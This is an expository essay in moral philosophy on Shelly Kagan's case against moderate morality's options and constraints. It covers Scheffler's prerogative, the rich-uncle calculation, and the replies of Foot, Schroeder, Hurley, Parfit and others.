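# Defences of moderate morality against Kagan's case for extremism

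## What does Kagan argue against moderate morality?

Moderate morality is philosophers' name for what most people already believe about how much they owe to others. It holds that people do not always have to do the most good they can, so someone who could spend every free evening at a soup kitchen may spend most of them at home. It also holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that neither belief has a sound defence. He addressed the first in a 1984 review article and both in a 1989 book. *Précis of The Limits of Morality* (Kagan 1991) describes the book as a "sustained attack" on the two beliefs.

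In *The Limits of Morality*, Kagan (1989) claimed that, among the acts not otherwise forbidden, we must always do the one with the best expected outcome. He conceded that this demand strikes people as outrageous, that few of us believe it and that none of us live by it. He called it "deeply counterintuitive" but maintained that it is true.

### Consequentialism, options and constraints

The simplest theory that makes this demand is consequentialism, on which an act is permissible if and only if no alternative open to the agent would have better consequences. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, describes the theory as working in two stages. The consequentialist first ranks possible outcomes from best to worst, from a standpoint that is the same for everyone, and then requires each person to bring about the highest-ranked outcome she can. Because outcomes are uncertain,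 most versions use expected value. Consequentialists disagree about the ranking. Classical utilitarians rank by total satisfaction, while others add further goods.

The agent's own welfare counts in the ranking exactly as much as anyone else's. If you want to watch television tonight but would do more good at the food bank, then watching television is wrong, and if you would do more good still by delivering medical aid in Africa, then going to the food bank is wrong too. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, which separates two complaints that people often confuse. The first is that consequentialism demands too much of the agent, as in the television case, and the second is that it permits too much, because it allows killing, lying or breaking a promise whenever doing so would leave the world even slightly better.

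The remedy for excessive demands is an option, a moral permission not to do what would have the best outcome. Say you have saved $1,000 for a family holiday, and a food agency could use it to keep several people from starving. If you have an option here, you may keep the money or give it away. Giving it away would go beyond what you had to do, and philosophers call such acts supererogatory.

A constraint keeps morality from permitting too much by prohibiting some kind of act even when the act would have the best outcome. For example, a charity fundraiser might raise far more for the hungry by lying to donors about where the money goes. A constraint on lying would forbid this, even though the hungry would gain more than the donors would lose. The handbook chapter *Deontology* notes that defenders of constraints disagree about how strict constraints are. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to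 prevent a murder, while others think a constraint may be broken when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

Kagan emphasizes the odd structure of constraints. A consequentialist can count each killing as very bad when ranking outcomes, which gives everyone the shared goal of fewer killings. Suppose that the only way to stop someone else from killing two innocent people is to kill one innocent person yourself. The shared goal requires you to kill the one, but a constraint forbids it, even though one more person will be killed if you obey. A constraint therefore gives each person a separate aim, that she herself not kill. Philosophers call such aims agent-relative and the shared goal agent-neutral.

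### Three positions and a table

In Kagan's classification, the moderate accepts both options and constraints. Berkey's dissertation *Against Moderate Morality* (2012), which defends a version of Kagan's conclusion on other grounds, illustrates this position with a case Peter Singer made famous in 1972. You pass a pond in which a child is drowning. The moderate holds that it would be wrong to walk on, even if wading in would ruin your expensive clothes, but that you do nothing wrong if you refuse to give up most of your wealth to help the desperately poor.

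An extremist, in Kagan's sense, accepts no options. She agrees about the pond and sees no reason to limit the duty to help to such cases. If the $1,000 would do more for the hungry than the holiday would do for your family, she thinks you must give it away, and that you must consider the question again next month.

Minimalists, at the other end, hold that we have little or no duty to promote the good, even when doing so would require no sacrifice. If a pedestrian sees a stranger about to step in front of a bus and could save him by calling out, a minimalist would say the pedestrian may stay silent. Some libertarians hold roughly this view, accepting duties not to harm or interfere with others but no duty to help them. Egoists reach it more directly, because they think each person need only look after her own interests.

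Berkey treats extremism and minimalism as ranges of views. For example, he thinks a theory that lets well-off people keep a tenth of their wealth, but otherwise requires them to save anyone on the verge of death, is too extreme for a moderate to accept. This makes sense if the question is how much a theory demands of people in practice. But Kagan's argument concerns only whether there are any options, so this report uses "extremist" in the strict sense.

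A theory can have options or constraints without having both. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, accepted independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises. He also held that you must produce as much good as you can whenever no such duty stands in the way, so his theory had constraints but no options. Scheffler described the reverse combination in 1982 and knew of no earlier discussion of it. His "hybrid" theories contain an option he called an agent-centred prerogative, which lets agents give their own interests extra weight up to a limit. They contain no constraints, which he called "agent-centred restrictions", so it is always permissible to do what is best overall.

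| | No options | Options |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Consequentialism | Scheffler's hybrid theories |
| Constraints | W. D. Ross | The moderate, and ordinary morality |

Scheffler was less committed to hybrid theories than many of his critics assumed. In the preface to the revised edition, he wrote that his main aim had never been to advance a new theory, but to show that it is much easier to find a rationale for prerogatives than for restrictions. He used hybrid theories to make that contrast vivid.

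Extremism in the strict sense covers the whole left-hand column of the table. It requires us to do the best of the acts *not otherwise forbidden*, which leaves room for constraints. Someone in Ross's corner of the table may not embezzle from her employer to pay for famine relief, but must still give away her own salary until giving more would do more harm than good. Kagan's book can obscure this because, as Berkey points out, it uses "extremism" and "consequentialism" interchangeably. But Kagan made the distinction himself in his 1984 article, *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, where he said that a theory could forbid certain means and still require agents to promote the good by every remaining means. He set constraints aside in that article and attacked them separately in the book.

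Kagan attacks both options and constraints. If only the attack on options succeeds, the moderate has to adopt Ross's position, constraints without options. If only the attack on constraints succeeds, she has to adopt Scheffler's, options without constraints. Kagan thinks both attacks succeed, which leaves consequentialism.

The table doesn't show how wide the options are, and Kagan's argument depends on this. A libertarian who thinks we never have to help anyone accepts constraints and very wide options, so he falls in the same cell as the moderate. But the moderate thinks we must sometimes help, as when a child is drowning in a pond, and Kagan's argument begins from that claim.

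### The argument step by step

Suppose that you can save a drowning child at the cost of a pair of shoes. The moderate says that you must. The natural explanation is that the child will otherwise die, her death would be a terrible loss, and you can prevent it. Kagan generalises this into a reason to bring about the better outcome, which settles this case because nothing of any weight opposes it.

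Next, raise the price. Saving the child will now cost you your savings, or both your legs, or your life. At some point on the way up the moderate will say that you no longer have to do it. Yet the child is the same and so is the loss if she dies. Kagan finds it hard to believe that the reason to save her vanishes as the price crosses some line and would reappear if the price fell again. It is more plausible that the reason is there throughout. It is a pro tanto reason, one that always has weight but can be outweighed, and because it is present in every choice, it is a *standing* reason to promote the good. (A moderate can resist this step by offering a narrower explanation of the duty to rescue, and some have.)

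If there is always a reason to do the best act, then whenever the moderate says that you may do less, they must explain why that reason doesn't generate a requirement. Most people will immediately point to the cost. You need not give your legs for a stranger because they are your legs and you would lose them. Kagan calls this the appeal to cost, and he thinks it is the moderate's most promising argument. It fits the cases, since the permission seems to appear just as the cost gets high, and people actually excuse themselves this way when they have not done their best.

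Kagan next asks what else the appeal to cost would permit, since refraining from harm can also be costly. Suppose you need not pay a million dollars to save a stranger's life. Now suppose you could get a million dollars by murdering a different stranger. If you refrain, you end up a million dollars poorer than you might have been, just as you would if you paid for the rescue. If a cost of that size is enough to defeat the reason to save a life, it is unclear why it should not also defeat the reason against taking one. No moderate wants that result, because it would undermine the other half of ordinary morality, the prohibition on doing harm.

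The moderate can reply that killing is different because there is a constraint against it. Even if that is right, the defence of options now depends on constraints, and Kagan asks for a defence of those. The two usual candidates are that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that intending harm is worse than foreseeing it. Kagan argues in the book that neither distinction can justify constraints. He asks three questions about the first. What exactly is the difference between doing harm and allowing it? Why does that difference matter morally? And even if it does matter, why should it yield an agent-relative prohibition and not merely a goal of reducing the amount of harm that people do? The last question again concerns the odd structure of constraints. If there is something especially bad in the relation between a murderer and a victim, then two such relations are worse than one, which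 seems to be a reason for killing one person to stop two murders.

One might instead try to derive options from constraints, on the grounds that if other people may not take my money, I may keep it. Kagan denies that this follows. He distinguishes a thin right, which only forbids others to force you to give something up, from a full right, which also permits you to keep it. Constraints establish only thin rights, and options require full ones. He made the same point in his 1984 article against David Heyd, who had argued in *Supererogation* (1982) that justice forbids requiring anyone to work ceaselessly for others, just as it forbids sacrificing individuals for the general happiness. Kagan replied that it can be wrong for society to impose a sacrifice on you even if you are morally required to make it yourself. This seems right. Nobody may take your shoes on the off chance that a child is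 drowning somewhere, but you are still required to ruin them if you come upon a drowning child.

The moderate therefore needs the cost to the agent to be weighty enough to defeat the reason to promote the good, or there will be no options. She also needs that cost to be outweighed by the reason not to harm people, or there will be no effective constraints. And she needs to explain this difference without merely restating the verdicts she wanted.

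Kagan argues for extremism by elimination. He rejects the moderate's supports one by one, so even if every step is sound, his conclusion follows only if he has considered all of them. He also relies on the moderate's concession that you have to save the child in the pond. A minimalist can deny this, and then there is no standing reason to block. Kagan makes little effort to refute minimalism, which he treats mostly as the position a moderate ends up in if her defence of options is too strong. His conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about a case. This is no great weakness for readers who are sure about the pond, but it is a little awkward because Kagan is unwilling to let moderates rest their own view on such judgements.

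### The rich uncle

Kagan first presented the conflict between options and the ban on harming in his 1984 article, as a short calculation directed at Scheffler. Scheffler had tried to state exactly how much extra weight his prerogative gives to an agent's own interests. Kagan found the formula garbled, since read literally it compares a difference between two magnitudes with a proportion, so he reconstructed it.

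Let O be the act with the best outcome and S the act you would prefer to do because it is better for you. Write L for the loss to others if you do S instead of O, and G for your own gain. A consequentialist lets you do S only if L is no larger than G. Scheffler's prerogative lets you multiply your own gains and losses by some number up to M before you compare them. So:

S is permissible if and only if L ≤ M × G.

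When the multiplier M is 1, this is consequentialism. As M grows, you have more room for your own projects, and if M were infinite, the result would be egoism. For any finite M, you must prevent losses to others that are large enough. You are also free not to use the multiplier, so you may always do O. This seems at first to be what a moderate needs, since some aid is compulsory, some is optional, and heroism is always allowed.

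Kagan then asks whether you may kill a rich uncle who will leave you $10,000 when he dies. Most people think you do not have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Kagan claims that any M large enough to allow you to keep your money would also allow you to kill your uncle.

Suppose $10,000 is worth 1 unit to you, and a life is worth 500 units to the person whose life it is. If you refuse to pay for the stranger's rescue, you gain 1 unit and others lose 500, so refusing is permissible only if 500 ≤ M × 1. The gain and loss are the same if you kill your uncle, so killing him is also permissible only if 500 ≤ M × 1. Ordinary people judge that refusing is permissible and killing is not, which would require M to be both at least 500 and less than 500.

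Changing M moves both thresholds together. The next table uses the crude assumption that each dollar is worth the same to you however much is at stake.

| M | You may let the stranger die if saving him would cost at least | You may kill your uncle if the legacy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
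| 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The argument does not depend on the figure of 500 or on the assumption about money. If losing $10,000 hurts more than gaining $10,000 pleases, the legacy can be raised until the two gains are equal. M can also vary, so that large personal sacrifices get a bigger multiplier than small ones, as several philosophers have proposed for independent reasons. The two cases still have the same gain and the same loss, so any rule based only on those two quantities has to treat them alike. Such a rule ignores whether you brought about the loss to others or failed to prevent it.

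A defender of the prerogative might accept a low M and say that we must give $10,000 to save a stranger. Plenty of people already suspect that they should give more than they do. With M at 10, you must pay anything short of half a million dollars to save a stranger, and you may kill your uncle for an inheritance only if it is at least that large. But a low M does not remove the problem. Nearly everyone thinks that you need not die to save two strangers. Your gain is one life and the loss to others is two, so M has to be at least 2. Now suppose that the only way to save your own life is to kill two people. The gain is again one life and the loss two, so you may kill them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, not even consequentialism allows that. Consequentialism lets you kill one to save two, which most people already find objectionable, but it forbids killing two to save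 one. Setting M below 2 would avoid this result, but you would then have to die for any two strangers who needed it, which leaves hardly anything of the prerogative.

The calculation is therefore a serious objection to a view that has only options. Such a view could add a constraint against harming, but Scheffler rejected constraints. It could instead confine the prerogative to cases of allowing harm, but Kagan complained that Scheffler offered no reason for doing so. Scheffler later modified the prerogative to meet the objection.

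The uncle case is less immediately threatening to the moderate, who already believes in constraints and can say that killing the uncle is forbidden whatever the formula yields. But the case shows how heavily she relies on that prohibition, since cost cannot supply the limit on its own. The constraint must come from somewhere else, and it must be one that a cost to the agent does not cancel in the way it cancels the duty to aid.

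### What a successful defence must deliver

Kagan's 1984 article reviewed three attempts to justify options: Heyd's, Scheffler's, and Thomas Nagel's in his lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*. Kagan judged that all three failed, each at a different point. Together, his objections give a set of tests that are useful even to someone who thinks he dismissed one of the attempts too quickly. The tests apply to a defence of moderate morality as a whole, so a moderate may meet one with her account of options and another with her account of constraints, provided the two accounts fit together.

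1. Some aid must be compulsory. A defence that frees people from every duty to help has proved too much. One of Heyd's arguments was that reasons to promote general welfare and reasons to pursue one's own ends cannot be compared in strength, so that an agent who follows her own ends goes against no stronger reason. That explains nicely why a great sacrifice is optional. It also makes a trivial sacrifice optional, because if the two sorts of reason really are incomparable, the reason to save a life never outweighs the reason to keep one's shoes dry. Kagan asked how reasons of incomparable kinds could become comparable just because one of them had become small. Another of Heyd's suggestions was that moral requirements are the minimum needed to preserve society. But society would survive perfectly well if nobody ever rescued a stranger at no cost to himself, so this would abolish the duty to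 do it.

2. Sacrifice must remain permissible. Nagel avoided Heyd's difficulty by making the two kinds of reason comparable. If you badly want to become a first-rate pianist, you have a reason to practise that other people do not share, and when this reason outweighs the reason to help others, you may practise. But then what of the person who gives up the piano and helps? By hypothesis she has acted on the weaker reason and disregarded the stronger, and a theory that counts this as a mistake has lost the saint along with the extremist. Kagan doubted whether any coherent account of reasons could avoid both Heyd's problem and Nagel's. Scheffler's prerogative arguably does so, since it allows you to give your interests extra weight without telling you to, and this is why the objection to Scheffler had to come from another direction.

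3. There must be no licence to harm. Whatever lets you keep $10,000 while a stranger dies must not let you kill for $10,000. This is the test on which Scheffler's original proposal failed. A moderate who passes it by adding a constraint takes on the further job of defending the constraint, and her defence has to explain why a person may not kill one to stop two other killings, since a constraint that dissolved in that case would be an agent-neutral goal under another name.

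4. There must be a rationale. Kagan refuses to count the popularity of a verdict as a justification of it, a demand that some moderates reject. Scheffler at least tried to meet it. He began from the fact that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the weight those projects have from an impersonal standpoint, and he argued that a moral theory can sensibly take account of this fact by freeing them from the demand always to do what is best. Kagan granted the fact and asked why this was a sensible response to it. That people will not in general promote the good does not show that they may neglect it, or the quickest way to make any vice permissible would be to practise it widely. He preferred the consequentialist's response to the same fact, which is to count the hardship of abandoning a project as part of the badness of the outcome, and then to require the best outcome anyway.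 He also sketched two ways in which Scheffler's argument might be repaired. One is that a requirement must be able to motivate the people who are under it, and a general duty to promote the good cannot. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and they would not survive without some freedom from the impersonal standpoint. In 1984 he was unsure whether either could be made to work. By 1989 he had examined versions of both at length and rejected them.

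## Must a moderate accept a standing reason to promote the good?

Kagan's argument depends on the moderate accepting a standing reason to promote the good. If she can reject it, she may keep her evenings and savings without finding anything that outweighs the good she could have done with them. Several philosophers have rejected it, on quite different grounds.

### The case for the reason

Kagan argues that the moderate already relies on a standing reason to promote the good, because it explains verdicts that she accepts. He does not derive this reason from consequentialism. Three cases show how much the reason explains.

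Suppose you could save a stranger's life by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything yourself. Almost everyone thinks you must press it. A standing reason to promote the good easily explains this, since it favours pressing the button and nothing counts against doing so.

Now suppose that you have a boat and time for one trip. Two strangers are stranded on one rock and a third on another, and the trips are equally long and dangerous. Most people think you should go to the two, though John Taurek argued in 1977 that the numbers do not matter in such cases. If the strength of the reason to promote the good depends on how much good you can do, and the burden on you is the same either way, you have more reason to go to the two.

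Suppose you could give up a career you love and spend your working life on famine relief. Ordinary morality calls this admirable but optional. The standing reason to promote the good explains why the sacrifice would be admirable and not merely eccentric, since you would have a good reason to make it. But it does not explain why the sacrifice is optional, and Kagan thinks nothing else does.

A change to the boat case gives Kagan further support. If the sea is so rough that you would probably drown, then by ordinary standards you need not go at all. But if you decide to go anyway, it still seems wrong to sail past the rock with two people on it to reach the rock with one. If so, the reason to save more people remains even when the danger excuses you from going. This is better evidence that the reason persists as the required sacrifice grows than the general thought that reasons do not appear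 and disappear.

A moderate who denies the standing reason therefore needs another explanation of the button and boat cases, one that does not commit her to giving up the career.

### Foot on better states of affairs

Philippa Foot gave the most radical denial in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, an address published in 1983 and expanded in 1985. She thought people found consequentialism compelling because of one simple idea, that choosing a worse state of affairs over a better one is always wrong. Opponents usually reply that it is sometimes right, but Foot thought this conceded too much, and she asked what "a better state of affairs" meant.

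Scheffler's *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985) quotes both versions of Foot's answer at length. On her view, benevolence is a virtue that aims at the good of others, so a benevolent person compares outcomes. If she can ride out to rescue a small party or a large one, she will want to save the large one. But justice is also a virtue, with rules about truth-telling, rights and fair distribution. Where justice forbids an act, Foot held, we cannot ask whether the outcome that includes the act would be better. In 1983 Foot wrote that "good state of affairs" has no meaning in that use; in 1985 she dropped the sentence but kept the position. Voorhoeve, introducing an interview with Foot, compares her procedure to Wittgenstein's, because she takes a phrase that philosophers have made abstract and returns it to its everyday use in describing what a benevolent person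 should want.

Foot can account for both the button and the boat cases. Justice forbids nothing in either case, so a benevolent person presses the button and sails to the two. Foot also doesn't have to treat a refusal to press as a minor lapse. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she says that we may fail in charity, sometimes grossly, if we do not help people, even when they have no right to our help.

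Foot's argument has difficulty with the choice of a career. Justice does not normally forbid you to leave your job for famine relief, so on Foot's account it makes sense to compare the two lives, and a benevolent person can see which would do more for others. Kagan's extremist requires only the best act that is *not otherwise forbidden*. Foot's argument rules out talk of better outcomes where a constraint applies, but leaves it in place exactly where the moderate wants options. Foot could add that a benevolent person need not give up everything she cares about. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how much benevolence requires, and it does not follow from the meaning of "better".

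### Limited duties of aid

A less ambitious moderate can avoid talk of outcomes and hold that the duty to rescue is not an instance of anything more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for this, citing Fiona Woollard among others. You pass a drowning child on your way to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait. If saving the child were just one way of promoting the good, it would be wrong to stop, because the donation would save more people. But many think it would be wrong not to stop, and they conclude that the duty of emergency rescue is separate from any general duty of beneficence, and stronger.

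If they are right, Kagan cannot infer a general reason to promote the good directly from the case of the child in the pond. But a special duty of rescue can exist alongside a weaker general reason. Suppose that the donation would save ten thousand people. Many would then say that you should keep driving, and this is hard to explain unless the donation gave you a reason of its own.

An emergency duty is also too narrow. It concerns the person in front of you, but you must press the button even if the stranger it would save is unknown to you and on another continent. So the moderate has to widen the duty, perhaps to a duty to save a life whenever you can do so with little sacrifice. This requires you to press the button but not to give up your career, because that would be a large sacrifice.

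The wider duty gives poor results in the boat case. If it requires only that you save a life, you satisfy it by saving the one person. If you owe it to each stranded person separately, you cannot satisfy it, and you have to say that two claims outweigh one, which means that the duty grows stronger with the good you can do. In the rough sea, where the danger cancels the duty, it gives you no reason to prefer either rock. The moderate can add a rule that anyone who attempts a rescue must save as many as she can. This gives the right verdict, but nothing in the limited duty would have led anyone to expect such a rule.

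A ceiling on the sacrifice required for each rescue does not fully protect even the agent's career. Suppose the ceiling is $200 per life. Since there is always another life to save, someone on a salary of $40,000 will have given all of it away after two hundred rescues, without ever exceeding the ceiling. The moderate therefore needs a ceiling on the total, and the obvious basis for one is that the total has become a heavy cost to the agent. But this is the appeal to cost, which the moderate might as well have made against the standing reason.

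A duty limited to serious needs has the advantage of requiring you to press the button to save a life but not to make a stranger's lunch slightly nicer. By Kagan's reasoning you must press it in both cases, since each has some good on one side and nothing on the other, but this is much harder to believe about the lunch. The extremist can reply that lifting a finger is a small burden, and that if you had to press one of two buttons anyway, choosing the worse lunch for no reason would be spiteful. That is a decent reply, though calling someone spiteful is not obviously the same as saying that he broke a duty.

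Other philosophers keep a general duty to promote the good but weaken it. A satisficing duty might require you to do only a reasonable share of the good you could do, say two thirds. If your boat can reach either two people or one, you must go to the two, because one is only half. But if it can reach either three people or two, you may go to the two, even though both trips are equally hard for you. The duty can also be very demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it might not require you to die to save six people but still require you to die to save four of them, because it ignores how much you sacrifice. Kant's imperfect duties, which leave people latitude about when and how much to help, have a similar problem with the button. Some of their defenders answer that a person who will not help when helping takes almost no sacrifice has not really adopted the good of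 others as an end. This reply is sensible, but it again relies on the size of the sacrifice to distinguish the button from the career.

A moderate can refuse all these repairs and simply insist that she must press the button and need not give up the career. Kagan anticipated something like this in discussing Heyd's account of morality as the minimal conditions of social cooperation. He said that Heyd could add a modest principle of aid, but that the addition would be ad hoc because nothing in the account required it. The Canadian libertarian Jan Narveson adds no such principle and accepts that you have no duty to help even when helping requires no sacrifice. Against him, a moderate who has given up the standing reason and has no other ground for her limited duty can only repeat her verdict about the button. She may be right to keep that verdict, but Kagan shares it and can also explain it.

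### From "best" to "required"

Schroeder (2010), in *You Don't Have to Do What's Best!*, does not dispute the ranking of outcomes. He grants that giving more to famine relief may be very good but denies that this means you must do it. He sets aside any case in which a constraint applies or the agent wants to use an option, so he is challenging only the inference from "best" to "required". Kagan needs this inference when he says that an unopposed reason settles what you must do.

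According to Schroeder, defenders of the step usually rest it on the intuition that it is irrational to choose something worse when you know something better is available. If one paint is cheaper, tougher and a nicer colour than another, you would be crazy to buy the other one. He then tries to turn this intuition into a principle about what people must do.

The principle "Do what is best" fails when you don't know which act is best. Suppose you are in a rescue boat among 26 islands, and a hurricane will kill anyone you do not reach. You have time for one island. Island A has 99 people, and one of the other 25 has 100, but you do not know which. You know that going to A is not the best act, because going to the island with 100 people would save more. Yet any sane person would go to A. So the principle has to refer to expected value, which is 99 lives for A and 100/25 = 4 for each of the others.

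Expected value depends on a set of beliefs, and they cannot simply be the agent's own. Otherwise a driver who had never given pedestrians a thought would do nothing wrong by reversing into the street without looking. The revised principle is that agents must do what maximises expected value in light of what they *ought* to believe. Schroeder argues that this "ought" is itself a moral requirement, which no ranking of outcomes can supply. The intuition about the paint also no longer supports the principle, since the driver does not see a better act and choose a worse one. At most, she ought to have had a belief that would have made it irrational not to look.

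Schroeder shows with an example that "she must look" does not follow from this. You have promised to help in a laboratory full of toxic gas. If you go in, you must first take a counteragent, but if you take it and stay away, you will start a terrible epidemic. You ought to go, and if you went, you would have to take the counteragent. But if you are going to stay away, you must not take it. So we cannot infer what you must do from what you would have to do if you did as you ought.

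Schroeder thinks at most one principle survives, that you must do what you yourself believe has the highest expected value. He has doubts even about that. Someone might keep a thousand-dollar bonus because he believes his own concerns and strangers' needs are not comparable. If the belief is false and he ought not to hold it, then holding it is a moral mistake, but he has not broken any requirement that comes from the goodness of giving the money away.

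The laboratory example is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on the counteragent being dangerous unless you go in, whereas looking behind the car is worth doing whatever the driver believes. A defender of the step could drop the claim about irrationality and say that the available evidence determines what the driver must do. He would then need a new argument connecting good outcomes to requirements, and Schroeder is right that few people have offered one.

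A moderate who agrees with Schroeder could adopt scalar consequentialism, one of the views he recommends exploring. On this view, first proposed by Michael Slote, acts are better or worse and people have more or less reason to do them, but nobody *must* do the best one. Giving up the career is then admirable but optional, and unfortunately so is pressing the button. You have more reason to press than not to, and more reason to save two than one, but no requirement follows in either case. The view keeps all of Kagan's standing reason but gives up obligation, so it is close to minimalism about what we must do, though not about what we have reason to do. Schroeder also allows that requirements may come from another source. John Harsanyi based them on a hypothetical contract and William Paley on God's commands, and both concluded that we must maximise utility. A moderate would want a source that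 requires pressing the button but not giving up the career, and she would still have to say what it is.

Paul Hurley makes a related objection in *Beyond Consequentialism* (2009). He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a demand on the person who acts. Consequentialism calls the act with the best outcome right, but this does not show that people have decisive reason to do it, and many consequentialists admit that people often have good reason to do something else. Hurley argues that without an account of why we must pursue the best outcome, consequentialism makes no demands on us and so cannot be too demanding.

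Hurley's objection is strong against someone who begins with the theory, but Kagan begins with a verdict that the moderate accepts. The moderate cannot complain that nobody has told her why she must press the button, since she already says that she must. The objection has more force when Kagan moves from the button to the career, because there the agent has strong reasons of her own and the moderate has conceded no requirement. But by then the moderate is no longer denying the standing reason. She is asking how her own reasons affect it, and whether they can make the second-best act permissible.

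### What the denials do for constraints

Foot's argument seems to support constraints more than options. If "better outcome" has no meaning where justice forbids an act, then someone who refuses to kill one person, even to prevent two killings, is not choosing the worse outcome, and the paradox of constraints disappears. Foot ended *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* by inviting readers to suppose that there is "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs. She observed that the goodness of total states of affairs played no part in Aristotle's ethics or in John Rawls's account of justice.

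Scheffler was not persuaded by Foot. People who have never been consequentialists say that violating someone's rights would produce better results on the whole, often to explain why a choice is hard. Foot has no general objection to adding up benefits across people, so it is difficult to see why the sum should become meaningless when it includes an injustice. Scheffler also restated the paradox without mentioning states of affairs, asking how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when doing it would reduce the number of equally objectionable acts. This version assumes only that fewer such acts would be preferable to more. His complaint that Foot makes it a mystery why consequentialism ever troubled anyone is weaker, because confused questions can be very troubling.

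Scheffler considered that Foot could resist by saying that the virtues are traits that make a person's own life go well, so that a just person aims not to commit injustice and need have no view about the total amount of injustice. But then injustice would be wrong because it is bad for the unjust person, which is not what we ordinarily think is wrong with it. Scheffler traced the paradox to the familiar idea that if you accept that a goal is desirable, and one act will achieve it better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that act. He allowed that there may be more to practical reason than this, but thought someone still had to show how constraints fit into it.

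If, as Schroeder argues, the fact that an outcome is best never settles what you must do, then a surgeon is not obliged to kill his healthy visitor just because the outcome would be better. But some philosophers defend constraints by saying that, from the agent's own standpoint, killing is worse than letting more people die. Schroeder's argument applies equally to them, because it implies that we cannot infer that an act is forbidden from how bad it is, however we measure its badness.

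The limited duty of aid does the least to support constraints. The surgeon can save five people without sacrificing anything himself, since the visitor would bear the loss, so a duty to save lives when it requires little sacrifice from you applies to him in full. Only a constraint against killing requires him to leave the visitor alone.

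## What kind of consideration can make a second-best act permissible?

A moderate who accepts the standing reason to promote the good needs something to oppose it. When reasons conflict, you should normally do what the stronger one supports, as when you weigh the forecast against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. But moderates believe we sometimes have options. If you could give $1,000 to famine relief or spend it on a family holiday, they think you may do either. So whatever makes the holiday permissible must be strong enough to keep the gift from being required, but not so strong that giving becomes a mistake.

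### Kagan's dilemma

Kagan objected that Heyd and Nagel each secured only half of what a moderate needs. If the reasons are incomparable, as Heyd held, giving away the $1,000 is optional, but so is pressing the button that would save a stranger. Nagel compared a person's own reasons with her reasons to help others. He held that anyone has a reason to want your headache to stop, but that other people have little or no reason to care whether you become a first-rate pianist, since we adopt our ambitions but not our dislike of pain. When the pianist's own reason to practise is stronger than her reason to help others, she may practise, but if she helps them instead, she acts on the weaker reason. Kagan doubted that any coherent account of reasons could avoid both problems.

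He also thought Nagel had argued at length for a claim the moderate doesn't need, that the pianist's ambition gives other people no reason to promote it. Even if everyone had some reason to want the pianist to succeed, an extra reason that only she had could still be enough to free her from having to help others. The moderate instead needs to explain why she has that extra reason.

Heyd had another suggestion, which did not involve weighing the agent's interests. He thought that giving is especially valuable when it is wholly optional, which would be a reason not to make it compulsory. Kagan thought the idea was probably that people who go beyond duty act out of concern for others and not because they must. But people can have a duty and still act out of concern. Parents must feed their children, and most do it out of love.

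### Weighing once

The simplest way to escape the dilemma is to keep Nagel's picture and adjust the weights of the agent's reasons. She has a reason to promote her own good and a reason to promote everyone's good. Both are *requiring reasons*, meaning that each tends to make an act obligatory. We weigh them against each other once, and she must do what the stronger one supports.

Suppose your reason to promote your own good is exactly ten times as strong, unit for unit, as your reason to promote other people's. You can keep one unit of good or give it up to produce some amount for others. You must give it up if they would get eleven units and keep it if they would get nine, so you have a choice only if they would get exactly ten. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kagan raised this problem in *The Limits of Morality*, and it is a serious one for moderates, who think we have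 such choices in most of life.

Derek Parfit answered in *On What Matters* (2011) that the weights of reasons are imprecise. A great sprinter may be neither a better nor a worse athlete than a great swimmer, nor exactly as good, since being a hundredth of a second faster would not make her the better athlete. But both are clearly better athletes than someone who can barely run or swim. If reasons are like this, there could be a range, say from five to twenty units for others, in which neither reason is stronger and you may act on either, while above twenty you must help.

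Parfit's reply to Kagan is better than it may look. Kagan had considered reasons that cannot be compared at all and reasons that can be compared exactly, but Parfit's can be compared only roughly. This allows help to be compulsory when the gain to others is large enough, and optional across a range of smaller gains.

But the range of imprecision has to be as wide as our options are, and nothing guarantees that it is. The reasons themselves must also be imprecise, rather than just hard for us to weigh, because the moderate thinks that you may keep the money, and not merely that nobody could blame you for thinking so. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert, who defend a different account, asked in 2012 whether there would be no options at all if the weights turned out to be precise. It would be strange if the permission to spend an evening at home depended on such an abstruse question.

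Cases below the range are also a problem. Suppose you can have nine units yourself or give another person ten. Ten is not much more than nine, so your reason to favour yourself easily outweighs your reason to give, and you must keep the nine. The generous act would be wrong, even though it has the best outcome. The moderate could avoid this by making the range begin exactly where the two gains are equal, so that you may always do what is impartially best. But it would be odd for an imprecise range to have an exact lower limit, especially one that happens to avoid this problem.

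### Weighing twice

Some philosophers separate what you have most reason to do from what morality requires, and weigh the same reasons differently for each. Michael Slote and Douglas Portmore proposed versions in which your reason to promote your own good is non-moral. What you ought to do all things considered depends on all your reasons weighed together. Moral obligation has a separate rule, which Daniel Muñoz states in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* (2021): an act is obligatory only if the moral reason for it outweighs the combined moral and non-moral reasons for any alternative.

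Suppose moral reasons concern only other people's good, and your own good counts ten times as much. You can give another person ten units or keep nine. The moral reason to give weighs 10, and the non-moral reason to keep weighs 90. Giving is not obligatory, because 10 is less than 90, and keeping is not obligatory, because there is no moral reason to keep, so you may do either. If the other person would gain a hundred units, the moral reason to give would weigh 100 and you would have to give. This account therefore gives the moderate both obligatory aid and a wide range of options, without relying on imprecision.

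This view makes generosity irrational. All things considered, you ought to keep the nine, so a person who gives them up does something morally admirable but contrary to the balance of her reasons. Nagel's problem now arises for rationality instead of morality. Most people who admire saints don't think saints are making an error, which counts against the possible reply that acting against the balance of their reasons is just what makes saints remarkable.

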